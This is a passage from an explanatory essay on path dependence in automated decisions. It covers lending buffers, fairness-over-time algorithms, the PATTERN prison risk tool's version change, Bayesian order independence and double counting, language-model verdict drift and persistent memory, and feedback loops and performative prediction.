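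Another option is to require two low scores in a row. The customer at 610 would have only a 6 percent chance of scoring below 600 in both of two given reviews. This rule applies the same standard to holders and newcomers on any one day, but it delays every justified removal until the second review.

None of these rules is enough if a new model shifts the whole scale. If it scores everyone 30 points lower, the customer at 610 averages 580 and has an even chance of losing the status at the next review, despite the buffer. The lender should first adjust the scale so that a score of 600 means the same as before. This protects only the average customer, because a new model can move two people with the same old score in opposite directions.

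### Promising never to treat people worse

A buffer zone makes reversals rarer, but an institution could also rule some of them out. Swati Gupta and Vijay Kamble worked out what this would cost in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*. Let x_s be the decision about an earlier applicant and x_t the decision about a later one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better for the applicant. Let d be the largest difference in treatment that the differences between the two applicants justify. Their two definitions then amount to:

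fairness-across-time: |x_t − x_s| ≤ d

fairness-in-hindsight: x_t ≥ x_s − d

For identical applicants, d is 0, so fairness-across-time requires identical decisions forever, while fairness-in-hindsight lets them improve.

Gupta and Kamble measure the cost as *regret*, the difference between what the institution earns and what it would have earned under the best fair rule if it had understood its applicants from the start. In their example, a bank enters a new market knowing only each applicant's age, not whether younger or older people default more. Its first applicant is 18, and it must guess how much to lend. Under fairness-across-time, every later 18-year-old must get the same amount. If the guess was wrong, the bank loses money on every one of them, however much it learns.

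This is *linear* regret. If the mistake costs an average of $20 per applicant, it costs $20,000 after 1,000 applicants and $200,000 after 10,000. Gupta and Kamble proved that fairness-across-time makes linear regret unavoidable except in trivial cases.

Fairness-in-hindsight lets the bank start with small loans for everyone and increase them for good borrowers once it knows who they are. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, *Cautious Fair Exploration*, does this. In a broad range of settings, its regret is *sublinear*, which means the average loss per applicant shrinks towards zero. They also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm under the same constraint can make regret grow substantially more slowly.

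But it is hard to decide how large the first loans should be. Almost everyone repays a very small loan, so the bank learns little from it. The bank learns more from a larger loan, but it must then keep offering at least that amount to people it has learned are likely to default. Much of the burden also falls on early applicants, who get small loans even if they are reliable. A benefits agency that could never withdraw support would have a similar reason to be stingy at first. And if it approved people too readily, its mistaken approvals would accumulate.

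Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, allow decisions to get worse as well as better, but only gradually. They require consistency between any two decisions that are no more than K steps apart:

|x_t − x_s| ≤ d + γ

The allowance γ lets similar people get slightly different treatment. K must be finite, or an early mistake would restrict every later decision. The algorithm learns from each outcome as usual, then chooses the permitted decision closest to its latest model's recommendation. It needs at most K/γ extra decisions before it can follow an accurate model freely, which is 1,000 when K = 100 and γ = 0.1.

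For one person, this suggests phasing in a change. Arkansas cut Ethel Jacobs's home care from 46 hours a week to 35 at once. If it could have cut at most two hours every six months, she would have reached 35 two and a half years after the first cut. That would have left more time to find the software fault that put her in the wrong group, but it would have meant paying for more care if the cut had been correct.

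A change can be phased in for hours of care or loan sizes, but an agency can't approve three quarters of Amina's claim if the rules allow only yes or no. Heidari and Krause found that requiring similar yes-or-no outcomes can make learning impossible. They suggest keeping the probability of each outcome similar instead. The agency would then decide some claims by lottery, which would be unfair to claimants who are all entitled to support.

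### PATTERN's two versions

The history of PATTERN shows how much an update can change for individuals while the totals stay nearly the same. PATTERN is the tool the US federal prison system uses to predict each inmate's risk of reoffending, as the First Step Act of 2018 requires. It adds points for things such as youth, past crimes and recent misconduct, and subtracts points for education and completed courses, among others. Men and women have separate scales, and each inmate gets one score for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. Each score puts the inmate in a risk category (minimum, low, medium or high), and the higher of the two categories counts.

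The line between low and medium matters most. Eligible inmates earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those in the two lower categories can earn 15. Inmates can normally use these credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release only while they are in one of those two categories.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *PATTERN Risk Assessment* describes reassessment as an opportunity for inmates to reduce their scores. Reassessments are due every 90 or 180 days, though GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) found that the bureau didn't complete all of them on time. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) found that, depending on the scale, 25 to 35 percent of people were in a lower risk category at their last assessment than at their first, and 3 to 5 percent were in a higher one.

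The bureau began using version 1.2 in January 2020. That autumn, two outside consultants found mistakes in it, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Some were typing errors in the published scoring rules. For example, women's criminal history counted for twice as many points as it should have on the violence scale. Others affected the data used to develop the tool. The developers had counted each day of work in the prison industries programme as a separate completed course. When the consultants corrected the data and recalculated the weights, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

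They then applied version 1.2 and a provisional version 1.3 to everyone in custody on 28 November 2020. They had set the new category boundaries so that each category would stay about the same size. The table shows the results for 122,891 men.

| Category under 1.2 | Minimum under 1.3 | Low under 1.3 | Medium under 1.3 | High under 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,723 | 1,807 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 645 | 33,822 | 2,335 | 2 |
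| Medium | 0 | 2,793 | 18,782 | 2,536 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3,292 | 40,154 |

The change moved 13,410 men, or 10.9 percent, to a different category. Ordinary reassessment mostly moves people down, but this change moved 6,730 men down and 6,680 up. Of the men who changed category, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium, 2,793 in their favour and 2,337 against them, so the two lower categories together grew by only 456 men. Among 7,778 women, 9.8 percent changed category, and 248 of the 348 who crossed the same line moved up.

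The pandemic limited the effect on time credits because prisons were running few programmes. But the bureau also used the risk score as one factor in deciding who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic.

The first edition of the 2021 report promised to reassess all 14,170 people whose category differed between the two versions. A corrected edition reduced this to 1,745, the number affected by the typing errors alone, because the attorney general had not approved version 1.3. By fixing only the typing errors, the bureau avoided a second round of changes, but it kept using weights that it knew were unsound because they came from faulty data until version 1.3 replaced them. The department planned to make that replacement in May 2022.

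### Who kept their category?

Before adopting version 1.3, the attorney general raised the maximum score for men in the low category of the general scale from 32 points to 39. The Department of Justice estimated that this would increase the share of men in the two lower categories on that scale from 44 to 55 percent. The department wanted to let more people earn and use credits and to reduce racial disparities, but the change also kept the new weights from moving many people into a higher category.

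A hypothetical 35-year-old inmate has a diploma, doesn't need drug treatment, and has no misconduct or completed courses in prison. His current offence is not violent, but he has a moderate criminal record and committed a serious act of violence 12 years ago. Under the corrected version 1.2, he scores 28 on the general scale, which is low risk. Version 1.3 gives him less credit for his diploma and for not needing drug treatment, so his score rises to 33. The boundaries the consultants proposed would have moved him to medium risk, but the attorney general's boundaries keep him at low risk.

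If his violent act was eight years ago instead, he moves to medium risk anyway. His general score rises from 30 to 35, which is low under each version's boundaries. But version 1.3 counts past violence more heavily on the violence scale, so his score there rises from 21 to 25 even though nothing about him has changed. The attorney general left that scale's boundary at 25. The department planned to rescore everyone with version 1.3 and recalculate their time credits accordingly.

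A later rule gives some people *transitional protection*, a safeguard against losing an existing status because the method changes. Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act of 2018* (2023), people who have moved to a halfway house or home confinement keep the risk category they had at the time. That category can fall over time but can rise only because of their own actions, so a new version of PATTERN can't by itself raise it. This is close to fairness-in-hindsight, with an exception for misconduct.

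Inmates still in prison have weaker safeguards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), those who want to move to a halfway house or home confinement must have been in a lower risk category at their last two assessments. This prevents a single mistaken low score from qualifying someone, but an inmate whose category rises without explanation may need two more low scores to qualify again. A warden can approve the move anyway if the inmate would not be a danger to society and has made a good-faith effort to reduce their risk, among other conditions.

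Courts offer little help to inmates who want their PATTERN scores corrected. A 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia cites other rulings in which judges refused to correct an inmate's score and left the calculation to the Bureau of Prisons.

The bureau could have let everyone in a lower category keep it until something about them changed, much as the veterans' law protects existing disability ratings. In the November 2020 comparison, this would have covered 2,337 men and 248 women, or about 2 percent of inmates. But some of them may have been more dangerous than version 1.2 indicated, and other people would bear the risk. A narrower rule would let them keep every credit they had already earned, apply the new category only to future credits, and require a review of each case before the inmate lost the chance to leave prison early.

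## Should earlier judgments influence later ones?

A buffer zone deliberately gives weight to an earlier verdict, as does the rule that lets US inmates keep their risk category after moving to a halfway house. Other systems do so by accident, because an old verdict stays in the file and sways the next decision. Path independence rules out both deliberate and accidental influence. It requires *order independence*, where the same evidence leads to the same decision in whatever order it arrived, and *verdict independence*, where the system's past verdicts carry no weight beyond the facts behind them.

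A system can satisfy order independence but not verdict independence, or the reverse. A language model that reads Amina's medical letters in order of arrival and gives the last one extra weight violates order independence, even if her file contains no past verdicts. A program that reads the whole file at once but subtracts ten points for every past refusal violates verdict independence, even if it gives every letter equal weight.

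An order-independent judgment can still take dates into account. A borrower who defaulted five years ago and has paid on time since is a better risk than one who paid on time for five years and just defaulted. Order independence only requires that a lender who knows both dates reach the same decision whichever event it learned about first.

### Evidence in any order

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is order independent. It is easiest to use with odds:

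new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In an age-prediction example with invented numbers, 10 percent of accounts belong to minors, so the odds that an account belongs to a minor are 1 to 9. The system checks whether the user asks about homework and whether they are mostly active in the afternoon.

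| Per 100 accounts | Both | Homework only | Afternoons only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Adults | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

Sixty percent of minors and 20 percent of adults ask homework questions, a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the odds that the user is a minor from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Afternoon use also has a ratio of 3 on its own, but the two signals tend to occur together, partly because parents help with homework in the afternoon. Among users who ask about homework, 75 percent of minors and 50 percent of adults are active in the afternoon, so afternoon use adds a ratio of only 1.5. The final odds are 4.5 to 9, or 33 percent.

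The system would also reach 33 percent if it learned about the afternoons first. For any two pieces of evidence a and b,

P(a and b | minor) = P(a | minor) × P(b | a, minor) = P(b | minor) × P(a | b, minor)

and the same holds for adults. Both routes multiply out to the probability of seeing the two signals together, which doesn't depend on which came first.

This works only if the system adjusts each ratio for the evidence it already has. If it multiplies 3 by 3 without adjusting, it gets 50 percent in either order, which is consistent but wrong. If it adjusts the ratio for afternoon use but not the one for homework, it gets 33 percent in one order and 50 percent in the other.

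### Counting the same evidence twice

An old verdict causes a similar error when a system treats it as new evidence. Suppose the age system has only the homework as evidence, puts the probability at 25 percent, and stores a flag marking the account as possibly a minor's. At the next review the user's habits are the same, but the system also counts the flag as evidence. Minors' accounts are three times as likely as adults' to be flagged, so the system multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 50 percent. A third review raises the probability to 75 percent, although the system has received no new information about the user since the first.

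Double counting is easy to miss because the flag is three times as common among minors as among adults. But out of 1,000 accounts, 60 minors and 180 adults asked about homework, and the software flagged all 240. Once the system knows that a user asked about homework, the flag can't help it tell minors from adults, so the flag's likelihood ratio given the homework is 1. If the system restricts accounts when the probability that the user is a minor reaches 50 percent, double counting makes it restrict all 180 adults at the second review, when a correct calculation would restrict none.

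To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a system can carry its last probability forward and update it only with new evidence, or it can start again from the original probability of 10 percent and use the whole file.

An old verdict carries information if the evidence behind it is no longer available. If the agency has lost Amina's March medical report, an examiner's approval that month is some evidence of what it said. If the examiner also met her in person, the approval may reflect something the examiner noticed but never recorded. An old score can also help, since averaging it with a new one reduces random error. But averaging only makes the assessment of the same facts more precise, without adding new evidence.

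Institutions can double count each other's verdicts, too. A lender may treat three recent refusals on an applicant's record as three independent warnings, even when all three were based on the same credit file. In that case, the refusals add no evidence beyond the file, which the lender probably already has.

### Track records and reliance

Verdict independence allows a lender to consider a borrower's past behavior, such as three missed payments in 2024, but not a "high risk" rating that a lender gave the borrower because of it. The missed payments can count again next year because they are still evidence about the borrower, though the lender should count them only once in the new assessment.

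Some entries in a person's record are harder to classify as fact or judgment. A prison misconduct report describes an inmate's behaviour, but it also records an officer's judgment, perhaps on disputed facts. A risk tool that adds points for the report relies on that judgment. This is more defensible than relying on the tool's own previous score, because the officer saw something that wasn't in the tool's data, but it gives the inmate good reason to want a way to challenge the report.

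Reliance is another reason to look at the past. Amina signed a lease because the agency approved her, and that matters to what the agency should do now, even though it is no evidence that she is disabled. The agency can respect both points by keeping what it believes separate from what it does. Let p be the probability that a claimant qualifies, a the harm of paying someone who doesn't, and b the harm of refusing someone who does. Paying does less expected harm than refusing if

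p > a / (a + b)

If the two harms are equal for a new applicant, the agency should pay when p is above 50 percent. Refusing Amina would do twice as much harm, because she would lose her flat, so her threshold is 33 percent. If the evidence puts p at 40 percent for both, the agency should keep paying Amina and turn the new applicant down. It reaches these different decisions from the same probability, without counting Amina's earlier approval as evidence.

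### Continuity or path independence?

A presumption of continuity conflicts with strict path independence, which requires the same decision for two people with the same relevant facts today. Both principles lead to the same decision when the evidence clearly settles whether someone qualifies for support. They differ in doubtful cases, where the presumption favours people who already receive support.

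One solution is to treat reliance as a relevant fact about the present. Amina has a lease that depends on the money and the newcomer doesn't, so path independence allows different decisions. This describes Amina's case fairly, but path independence would mean nothing if every past verdict counted as a relevant fact. The agency should therefore consider an earlier approval only when the person has actually relied on it. Someone approved last week who hasn't yet received or spent anything has little claim to special treatment.

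This test favors people who can document what they have done. Amina has a lease to show, but another claimant may have turned down help from relatives, which is harder to prove. A general presumption protects both and is cheaper to run, but it also protects some people who never relied on anything. It makes most sense for support that nearly all recipients live on.

A rule can also protect existing recipients without dictating what anyone believes. Under the Social Security standard, for example, an earlier approval affects what the agency must show, but the examiner reads the medical evidence neutrally.

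Earlier refusals deserve less weight than earlier approvals, because people seldom rely on refusals. An agency may reasonably decline to reopen a refused claim every week when the applicant sends nothing new, because reviews cost money and each one risks a mistaken approval. But once the applicant sends new evidence, the agency should judge the whole file as if it had never refused the claim.

### Taking turns

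When people share something scarce, fairness may require a decision-maker to consider who has already received some. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B's people go unprotected for two months while A receives all of its doses.

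Alamdari and colleagues call such fairness *non-Markovian*, meaning that it can't be judged from the present situation alone. They distinguish between checking the totals at the end (*long-term* fairness), at regular intervals (*periodic*) and after every step (*anytime*). Both vaccine plans pass the long-term test, since the order of the deliveries doesn't change the final totals. The order does affect the monthly totals, and only the second plan passes that test.

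A system rarely needs the entire history to be fair in this sense. Someone sharing doughnuts among three children only needs to remember how many each child has had. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a fixed amount of memory is enough only if the measure of how each person has fared takes a limited number of values and a simple machine can track it step by step. A running total that grows forever does not meet this condition, but most real processes stop before the total gets too big to store.

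They also trained software to run a simulated doughnut shop with five customers who come and go. The best method kept a count of the doughnuts each customer had received. After every sale, it also worked out what would have followed if the counts had been different, and learned from those imagined cases. It shared the doughnuts more fairly than a neural network that had to form its own summary of past sales.

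The shop records who received what, not opinions of its customers, so this kind of memory is compatible with verdict independence. It suits the lotteries discussed earlier, where someone who just missed a place last year could get better odds this year. It doesn't suit questions of fact or entitlement. Amina is no less disabled because she received support last year, and a chatbot company can't treat a user as an adult now just because it treated them as a minor before.

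### Letting records lapse

The law can limit how long even accurate facts count against a person. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act generally bars credit bureaus from reporting missed payments and most other adverse items after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. The limits don't apply when the report is for a loan of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays at least $75,000 a year.

One reason for a time limit is that old evidence predicts less. For example, a default might at first triple the odds of another default, with the strength of that evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) halving every two years. A borrower whose risk was 10 percent before the default would then have a risk of 25 percent right after it, 16 percent after two years, 13 percent after four and 11 percent after six. Lenders would lose little by ignoring the default after seven years.

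The exception for large loans suggests that Congress thought old defaults still helped lenders predict repayment. The time limit therefore also rests on forgiveness, the idea that people should be able to start again even if their past is still slightly informative. Borrowers who never defaulted pay slightly higher interest rates as a result.

Under a fixed time limit, a default counts one day and not the next. Reducing its weight gradually would be smoother and would match the evidence better. But a borrower can easily check whether a credit bureau has removed an entry after seven years, and can hardly check whether a lender's model has given it the right weight.

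The starting date of an expiry period matters as much as its length. Under the US law, the period for an unpaid debt runs from the original missed payments, so it doesn't restart when a collection agency buys the debt. A scoring system can restart the period by accident. If it rates a borrower as high risk because of a default, stores the rating with today's date and uses it as an input next year, the default can keep affecting the borrower after the bureau has deleted it. An expiry rule must therefore apply to every verdict that depended on the expired fact, or make the system recalculate those verdicts without it.

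Different kinds of evidence should expire at different rates. A verified date of birth never goes out of date, but a month of algebra questions is weak evidence of who will be using the account in three years.

### The previous answer

A language model's earlier answers can affect its later ones even when the cases are unrelated. Companies often run many cases through one conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether this changes the verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether computer code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged every item alone, and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split, and Temkit repeated each test ten times.

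The earlier answers changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3 percent of comparisons. The figure was 29 percent for code, 11 percent for comments and 6 percent for meals. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because models that judged an item alone gave the same answer about 97 percent of the time. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. Close cases were again affected most, with an average shift of about 14 percentage points on the items where a model's answers varied most when it judged them alone, and 4 points on items where its answers never varied.

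Temkit concludes that a history of judgments mostly pushes models towards "no", even when it contains as many yeses as noes, but the paper's own figures cast doubt on this. In a follow-up on code, two of the models gave "yes" a probability of only 13 or 14 percent when they judged an item alone, and a higher probability after a history of either mostly yeses or mostly noes. The direction of the effect is unclear, but the share of verdicts that changed doesn't depend on the direction.

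In another test, three models judged 21 items in a single conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7 percent to 100 percent. An unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, so the rise alone doesn't show drift, as Temkit calls it. The overall difference from judging each item alone was not statistically significant. Mixing good and bad items removed the rise, as it would for any judge, but the verdicts then differed significantly from those the models gave to the same items alone, so balancing the order is no substitute for a new conversation.

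None of these items were people, and no model judged the same item again while able to see its earlier verdict. But if Amina's agency processed a whole morning's claims in one conversation, her result could depend on whose claims came before hers.

Order effects also appear when a model makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three older models play a shopkeeper who orders stock before knowing how much customers will want. In the simplest version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and unsold stock was worthless. The best order was 225 units when stock was cheap and 75 when it was expensive. Each model played 15 rounds and saw the result of each.

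When GPT-4o started with cheap stock, it moved 40 percent of the way from average demand to the best order. When it started with expensive stock, it later moved only 29 percent of the way for the cheap stock. People in an earlier experiment showed a similar gap, 36 percent against 24. GPT-4o's gap is about 8 units, which is small compared with its average shortfall of 49 units, and GPT-4 showed hardly any gap.

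In a study of stock ordering by Liu and colleagues, models reacted much more strongly than people to the latest result. The models had the probability of each level of demand, so the last round's demand didn't help predict the next. Yet after its biggest misses, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure 83 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. The study didn't involve benefit claimants, and newer models may behave differently, but a benefits system with the same tendency would give too much weight to the latest letter in the file.

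### Memories that follow the user

Starting a new conversation removes the previous answers, but a stored memory can bring old material back. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can tell when a stored preference doesn't matter. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86 percent of the time. The four models did so between 6 and 38 percent of the time, even though they were instructed to consider whether the memory applied. GPT-5 ignored it 12 percent of the time. The smallest of the four models did worst, although Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at this.

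*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about a user, followed by a question. In the median model, the user's stored beliefs or traits distorted the answer to an objective question in 97 percent of the test cases, and memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted it in 53 percent. The results show that nearly every model tested can fail in these ways, but the researchers had searched for cases that would cause such failures, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

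These experiments involved preferences, beliefs and personal details, not a system's verdicts on the user, but a verdict can get into a memory in the same way. The test system in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) keeps a profile with separate sections for what the model has observed and for the user's personality traits, demographics and predicted behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to keep each entry unless a new message directly contradicts it. They chose this wording to imitate the products people use, which they describe as biased towards keeping old entries, and they acknowledge that it makes the profile likely to grow.

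If a system keeps an earlier judgment until new evidence contradicts it, a guess that the user is a teenager would last through hundreds of conversations about algebra, since nothing in them shows otherwise. This rule puts the burden of proof on users, who may not know that the system has made a guess.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way ChatGPT carries concerns about a user from one conversation to another. A separate model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general personalisation.

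The argument for these notes is the same as for adjusting likelihood ratios. A question about medicine doses is usually harmless, but it means something different when it comes from a person who talked about suicide yesterday. A system that started afresh each time would miss the difference. In OpenAI's own tests, which it designed to be difficult, the notes and related training increased the rate of safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others.

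OpenAI avoids much of the danger of double counting by recording facts, keeping the notes for a limited time and restricting their use. But the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps them or whether users can see or correct them. If a note wrongly described a novelist's research as a plan, the novelist might get guarded answers from ChatGPT for weeks without knowing why.

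Documents about how models should behave don't necessarily cover memory. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the intended behaviour of the company's models. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast explained that it doesn't fully describe ChatGPT, which has other parts, including memory and the enforcement of usage rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, warns against needlessly assuming that a user has bad intentions and points out that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. Both principles are harder to apply when Claude remembers earlier conversations. A stored note that a user "seems to have bad intentions" could make Claude suspicious of a harmless request, while a note of what the user said would let Claude judge the intention again.

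### Fresh starts, facts and corrections

The simplest remedy is to judge each case in a new conversation with no memory, which Temkit recommends for important decisions. A new conversation keeps other people's cases from influencing the judgment and old verdicts from being double counted. However, this approach takes more computing and discards useful facts along with the verdicts. For example, the 40-year-old who proved their age to Persona would have to prove it repeatedly.

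A system can keep earlier verdicts from influencing later ones by storing facts and deleting the verdicts. The record would read "asked about algebra on six afternoons in September" instead of "probably a minor", and each review would calculate the probability again. This only works if the record is a fair sample of the facts. A system that has already judged the user to be a probable minor may save the algebra questions and leave out the ones about mortgages, so the old verdict would still influence later reviews. Stored facts can also reveal more about a user than a verdict does, and many users would rather have a company store a single yes or no about their age than six afternoons of conversation.

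Letting the person see and correct dated entries deals with mistakes that the other two remedies would miss. An entry could record what the system observed and when, where the information came from, and when the entry will expire. The parent could then add that the algebra was a daughter's homework. After a correction, the system must also recalculate every verdict that used the entry, which it can't do if it has kept only a final probability.

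Users could abuse corrections, since a 15-year-old could also claim to have a daughter. The company can let users correct the record of what happened without letting them decide what follows from it, and it can ask for proof when a mistake would put a child at risk. Showing users some safety notes might do harm, for instance by telling someone who is planning violence which remarks revealed the plan. The company could have a person check those notes before they expire or are renewed.

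## When do a system's decisions shape the evidence for its next ones?

Even if a lender deletes all its old verdicts, they can influence its next decisions by changing the facts. Suppose it refuses a baker a loan for a new oven. Without it, her sales fall, and her accounts look worse when she applies again. The lender is partly responsible for that evidence, though it isn't counting any of it twice, as the age system did with its flag.

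### Five loops around one borrower

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops into five kinds by what a decision changes. Any of the five could affect Rosa.

A *sampling* loop changes who applies. Rosa may conclude that the lender doesn't want small bakeries, and never apply again. If other bakers also stop applying, the lender will have few of them among its applicants or in its records.

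An *individual* loop changes the person. Without the oven, Rosa earns less and really does become a worse risk. Her choices can also make her a better risk, for example if she takes a bookkeeping course to improve her chances.

A *feature* loop changes what the records show, whether or not the person changes. Borrowers who get a loan and repay it build up a credit history. Rosa would have repaid too, but she didn't get a loan, so her file stays thin and her score falls behind theirs.

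In an *outcome* loop, the lender approves Rosa but charges her more interest because its model rates her as risky. The higher payments make her more likely to default, and the lender then uses the default as evidence.

In a *model* loop, a system's decisions change the data it is later trained on. A lender only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them, so when it retrains its model, the new records cover only people the old model approved.

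The individual and feature loops can change Rosa's next score even if the lender never touches its model, because they change the facts used to calculate that score. The model loop works only through retraining, and it can harm people who have never applied before. For example, the lender may refuse another baker because it has no evidence that bakers repay. The other two loops can act both directly and through retraining. A default goes on Rosa's file as well as into the training data. A sampling loop keeps Rosa away directly but affects other bakers' scores only after retraining.

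### From 4 points to 64

Suppose two applicants score 602 and 598, and the lender approves anyone with at least 600. Each approval adds 5 points to a person's score, because repaying the loan improves their record. Each refusal removes 5, perhaps because the person turns to more expensive credit. After one round the applicants have scores of 607 and 593, and after six rounds 632 and 568. The gap between them has grown from 4 points to 64, and it keeps growing by 10 points a round.

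This invented example assumes that both people reapply every round, the approved one always repays, nothing else in their lives affects their scores, and the model and threshold stay the same. By the sixth round, most of the gap comes from the lender's own decisions, even though its rule looks path independent because it uses only the current score.

The loop would be weaker if old events lost their influence. If each score also moved a fifth of the way back towards 600 every round, the gap would be about 38 points after six rounds and would never exceed 50, but the second applicant would still be refused every time. Removing the penalty for a refusal would help that applicant more. A slightly higher income might be enough to get someone at 598 approved, while someone at 568 has to make up 32 points.

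Random errors in the scores would also give the second applicant a chance of approval, but that chance shrinks quickly as the loop lowers their score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, someone at 598 has a 45 percent chance of approval at the next review, while someone at 568 has less than a 2 percent chance.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but here they depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers, D(θ) for the data that result from using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

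PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data that θ_PS helps to produce:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

E means the average, and argmin picks the θ that makes it smallest. Retraining a performatively stable model on its own results gives back the same model. This stability describes the model, not whether its decisions about one person stay the same.

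Suppose 10 percent of bakers would default at the lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of risk the model predicts, the lender charges more, which adds half a point to the actual default rate. The lender first predicts 10 percent and sees 15 percent default. It retrains the model to predict 15 percent and sees 17.5 percent default, and continues until both figures settle at 20 percent. An auditor would then find that the model predicts the default rate perfectly, even though half of the defaults happen only because the predictions raised the interest rate.

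A performatively stable model isn't necessarily the one with the lowest performative risk. Suppose a default counts as 1, a repaid loan counts as 0, and the error is the squared difference from the prediction. If the lender predicts a 20 percent default rate and 20 percent of borrowers default, the average error is 0.16. If the lender instead predicted no defaults and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10 percent would default and the average error would be only 0.10. The error would be lower because fewer borrowers would default, even though the predicted default rate would be wrong. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from the lowest possible risk.

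The model with the lowest performative risk is not always good for the people it judges. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. In one example, heads would come up 60 percent of the time if nobody made a prediction. A stable model predicts 62.5 percent and is exactly right. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts about 67 percent, although heads then come up only 63 percent of the time. Its exaggerated prediction pushes the odds further from 50–50, which makes the result easier to predict. A lender that cared only about prediction error could similarly benefit from making risky borrowers more certain to default.

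Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if each percentage point in the predicted default rate added 1.2 points to the bakers' actual rate, the predictions would climb until every baker defaulted.

The basic theory also leaves out the lasting effects of earlier models, which matter for reassessment. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, it assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. This may be reasonable for drivers choosing a route, but Rosa would still be without her oven after the lender replaced its model. Some later versions of the theory include such effects.

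### Harmful and accurate

A model can harm people and look more accurate as a result. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit, and their earlier deaths match the model's predictions.

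Suppose 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40 percent chance of surviving with it and a 20 percent chance without it. The hospital's new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours widens the gap in survival between the two groups from 30 points to 50. Medical researchers often judge a model by how likely it is to rank a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. If the groups are the same size, this figure rises from 65 to 75 percent.

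Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem at first, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for the untreated patients and only 20 percent survived. Once the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, it will predict 20 percent and be right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same danger for a patient with severe lung failure. A model gives the patient a 9 percent chance of survival, just below the 10 percent required for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patient dies without ECMO, and retraining on such deaths lowers the model's prediction for the next similar patient.

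A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts by prompting effective help. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this a *self-negating* loop. In their example, a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that prevents it. The prediction then looks wrong because the care worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study models used to choose treatments. In the setting they analyse, if a model's predicted rates match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it, the model hasn't changed any outcomes.

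### Refusals that nobody can check

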